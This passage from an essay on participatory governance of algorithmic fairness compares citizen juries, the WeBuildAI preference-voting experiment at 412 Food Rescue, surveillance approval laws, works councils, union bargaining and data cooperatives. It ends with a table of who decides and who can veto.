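In 2019, Britain's data protection regulator and health researchers in Manchester asked two juries of 18 people to consider a similar conflict. The jurors spent five days discussing whether an AI system should be as accurate as possible or give up some accuracy to be easier to explain. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidneys to patients. For hiring and criminal justice, they gave explanations at least as much weight. Lay people can evidently adapt their choice to how a system is used, which a single national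 rule on fairness criteria could not do. However, the juries only advised the regulator.

A jury would decide a fairness criterion only if a law or contract obliged the deployer to adopt its choice. A politician's promise is not enough. President Macron told the 150 members of France's climate convention that their proposals would go forward "without filter", but he rejected three of the proposals as soon as the members reported in 2020, and his government weakened or dropped many others.

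Random selection prevents a sponsor from filling the panel with friends, but the sponsor can still choose the question and the experts. A lender could ask jurors to compare two criteria without telling them that it could stop scoring people. Organisers can reduce this risk by having an independent group, with members from both sides of the dispute, approve the evidence. They can also let jurors call their own witnesses and reject the question.

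Some political scientists object that a random panel leaves no organised group behind. Once the jurors go home, nobody is watching if the lender moves its cut-off a year later. Lasting groups such as unions and patients' associations can keep watch, and they have a reason to compromise because they will have to bargain with the same opponents again.

David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes such a public, which formed around the algorithm that allocates donated kidneys in the United States. An early plan would have given kidneys to the patients who were expected to gain the most years of life, and critics objected that it discriminated against older people. Doctors, patients and donors' families argued for about a decade. Under the compromise that took effect in 2014, patients expected to live longest after a transplant get priority only for the 20% of kidneys expected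 to last longest. Most of those involved could accept this, though few got everything they wanted. The delay did harm, because patients were waiting for kidneys throughout that decade, and an employer is unlikely to wait that long to buy hiring software.

Permanent institutions can give random panels some of this staying power. Since 2019, the German-speaking region of Belgium has had a standing council of 24 citizens, who choose topics for assemblies and follow what happens to the assemblies' recommendations. The regional parliament must explain why it rejects any recommendation. The council would therefore notice if a criterion was quietly abandoned, but could not restore it.

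### Voting on learned preferences

Another idea is to build a model of each person's views and let it vote for them. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh that sends surplus food from shops to organisations such as food pantries. Its dispatchers sent 70% of donations to 20% of the organisations. The charity wanted an algorithm that would spread the food more fairly without making volunteers drive much farther. The 23 participants were three members of staff, eight recipient organisations, six volunteers and six donors.

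1. The researchers chose eight facts for the algorithm to consider, including travel time, local poverty and how recently an organisation had received food. They took these from earlier interviews with people involved in the service.
2. Each participant saw 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and said which should get a donation.
3. A model learned from these answers how much weight the participant gave to each fact. In symbols, participant i's model gives a match the score βᵢ · x, where x is the list of facts and βᵢ the list of weights.
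4. Participants could also write a scoring rule themselves. Of the 15 who finished every stage, ten thought the learned model represented them better and five preferred their own rule.
5. For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible organisations. Under a voting method called the Borda rule, the organisation in position k out of m gets m − k points.
6. The program adds up the points and shows the top 12 organisations to a dispatcher, who makes the final choice.

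If one model ranks three organisations a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, then b wins with three points, against two for a and one for c.

All but one of the participants wanted some groups to have more influence than others. According to *WeBuildAI*, they gave staff 46% of the voting power on average, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Since only three members of staff took part, each staff member's model counted about five times as much as a recipient organisation's. Lee and colleagues explain that the people who ate the food had no vote because they had no experience of how the service worked and the charity did not have their contact details. Staff of the recipient organisations were supposed to represent them.

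The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations.

| | Dispatchers | Participants' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between organisations (Gini index; 0 is perfect equality) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations to the half of organisations that received least | About 5% | About 20% |
| Median poverty rate where the food went | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm improved on the dispatchers in every row, so at this point the charity did not have to trade fairness against distance. Choosing recipients at random would have lowered the Gini index to 32, so much of the gain in equality probably came from no longer relying on dispatchers, who tended to remember the same few organisations. The participants' influence is clearer in the poverty figures, because random choice would not have favoured poorer areas. The test could not show whether volunteers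 would have accepted the new trips.

Food Rescue Hero's *harnessing data for fairer food distribution* describes a later tool, Suggested Nonprofits, that recommends recipients to dispatchers, and reports that 412 Food Rescue has found it valuable. Its purpose is similar to the earlier tool's, but the participants' models may no longer vote on donations.

Taking part demanded four or five sessions over a year, at $10 an hour, and eight of the 23 participants dropped out before the end. In return, participants' models could vote on every donation without taking up any more of their time. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that people could not be expected to vote a hundred times a day. But if a participant's opinions change, the model still votes according to the old ones until someone retrains it.

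*What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) objects that people can only rank the options they are given, and that their rankings may not express everything they need. Whoever writes the list can also change the winner. Suppose three panel members prefer equal precision to equal selection rates and two prefer the reverse. Under the Borda rule, which gives an option one point each time a member ranks it above another option, equal precision wins by three points to two. The vendor then adds equal error rates, which all five members rank just below equal selection rates. Equal selection rates now wins by seven points to six, although nobody has changed how they rank the original two. Participants could guard against this by controlling the list.

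If a lender copied the method exactly, people's models would rank applicants one by one and the error rates in each group would be whatever resulted, so people would not be choosing a fairness criterion. A vote on complete versions of the system, like the comparison suggested earlier for bail, would avoid this problem.

*Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that people could contribute whole AI models whose choices are combined, with votes perhaps weighted by contribution. The researchers assembled and ran the paper's own systems centrally, so control over them was not shared. Weighting by contribution would favour organisations with plenty of data over the people they score.

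### Laws that require approval

More than 20 American cities and counties have passed laws that require police and other agencies to get the elected council's approval before acquiring surveillance technology. The agency typically publishes a report on the technology's effects and a policy for its use, then answers questions at a public hearing. In some places, including Oakland and San Francisco, residents can sue over violations. Amsterdam's city council heard about Smart Check only when the system was ready to launch, whereas a law of this kind would have required a vote.

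Most of these laws don't cover systems that score welfare claimants or defendants, but a city could extend them. An agency would then have to name its fairness criterion in the policy. Residents would get a hearing, but the council would decide whether to reject the criterion or approve it on conditions. In 2023, San Diego's council approved a plan for about 500 streetlight cameras with number-plate readers, although the city's Privacy Advisory Board had advised rejecting it.

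Agencies complain that approval takes too long. In 2024, San Francisco's voters let the police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before seeking approval. A council may find it harder, though, to refuse a system that officers already rely on. For a fraud model, the city could instead allow a trial in which the scores do not affect anyone's benefits.

Organised groups can also dominate a hearing. Police unions, vendors and civil liberties campaigners will probably attend, while a person wrongly flagged by the system may not know the system exists. Interested parties can dominate an ordinary purchase too, though, since the vendor and the agency may be the only participants.

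### Works councils and collective bargaining

In German workplaces with a works council, which the staff elect, the employer needs the council's consent to introduce technology capable of monitoring workers' behaviour or performance. The employer also needs consent for guidelines on selecting people for hiring, transfer or dismissal, and since 2021 the law has specified that this includes guidelines AI helps to draw up. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with a neutral chair makes a binding decision. The council can call in an AI expert at the employer's expense, which removes one of the obstacles that stop most affected people from judging a system.

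A works council could refuse to approve hiring software unless the employer kept selection rates roughly equal. This is partnership on Arnstein's ladder, but fewer than half of German private-sector employees have a works council, and the courts have limited what councils can block. In 2024 a Hamburg court refused to let a council stop employees from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not use those accounts to monitor them. Councils also represent people who already have jobs, so employees have a real share in decisions about promotions and dismissals, while rejected applicants still depend on others, who may prefer rules that favour their friends. Discrimination law therefore has to protect applicants from both the employer and the council.

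Unions can win similar rights through bargaining. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months and won a contract that barred studios from requiring them to use AI and made studios tell them when material they were given was AI-generated. The threat of arbitration or another strike gave the studios reason to comply. Workers with little bargaining power could not easily get such terms.

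Another way to transfer the decision is to go to court. Italian unions sued the delivery company Deliveroo over a ranking that gave reliable riders first choice of shifts. The ranking marked riders down for missing a shift whatever the reason, and in 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that this discriminated against those who had been ill or on strike. Deliveroo had to pay €50,000. The unions established that treating every absence identically was the wrong idea of fairness, but only after riders had worked under it. Metcalf and colleagues report that drivers in the Netherlands won a case requiring Uber and its competitor Ola to disclose their data and how they used it.

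### Control over the data

People can sometimes gain power over a system by controlling the data it learns from. In a data trust, trustees manage data with a legal duty to act for the people it concerns. In a data cooperative, the members own the organisation and elect its board. MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, lets members decide which medical studies may use their records. Britain's Open Data Institute explored data trusts in three pilots in 2019, on wildlife crime, food waste and city services. None of the pilots gave people control over a system that scored them.

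Indigenous organisations have gone furthest. Mushkani notes that in some Indigenous language projects the community has authority over licensing and conditions of use. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech from its community in ten days and built its own speech recognition system. It releases data only under a licence meant to ensure that Māori benefit, and it has turned down companies that wanted the recordings. Because it controls both the data and the system, it comes close to the top of Arnstein's ladder. It could, for instance, require the software to make mistakes equally often with speakers of each dialect.

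The power to choose a fairness criterion depends on having data that nobody else can get. A lender holds its customers' repayment records and, as Kasy points out, can predict how one borrower will behave from the records of others. Borrowers would need a law giving them collective rights over those records before they could set a fairness criterion for their use. Arnstein also reports a worry that people may win community control without enough money to make it work. A cooperative that cannot afford statisticians may have to trust the developer's figures.

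### Who holds which right

In the table, "the right to decide" means the right to choose the fairness criterion. The entries for juries and assemblies depend on whether a law or contract makes their choice binding.

| Proposal | Who is heard | Who decides | Who can veto the system | Who can enforce the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation and impact assessment | Affected people, if invited | Deployer | Nobody outside, unless the law gives a regulator this power | Regulator, and the public where it can sue |
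| Public input to language models | People the company recruits | Developer | Developer | Nobody outside the company |
| Advisory jury or assembly | Randomly chosen citizens | Sponsor | Sponsor | Nobody, though some sponsors must give reasons |
| Binding jury or assembly | Randomly chosen citizens | The panel, within its remit | The panel, if its remit allows | Courts |
| Voting on learned preferences | Participants | Participants' models, among the designer's options | Deployer | Nobody, without a contract or law |
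| Approval ordinance | Residents, at a hearing | Agency proposes, elected council approves | Elected council | Council, and residents where they can sue |
| Works council | Employees, through elected representatives | Employer and council, or a conciliation committee | Works council, subject to conciliation | Labour courts |
| Collective bargaining | Union members | Employer and union | Neither, unless the contract says so | Arbitrators, courts and the threat of a strike |
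| Data trust, cooperative or Indigenous data governance | Members or the community | Members, trustees or the community, through conditions on the data | The same people, but only over use of their data | Courts, through contract, licence or trust law |
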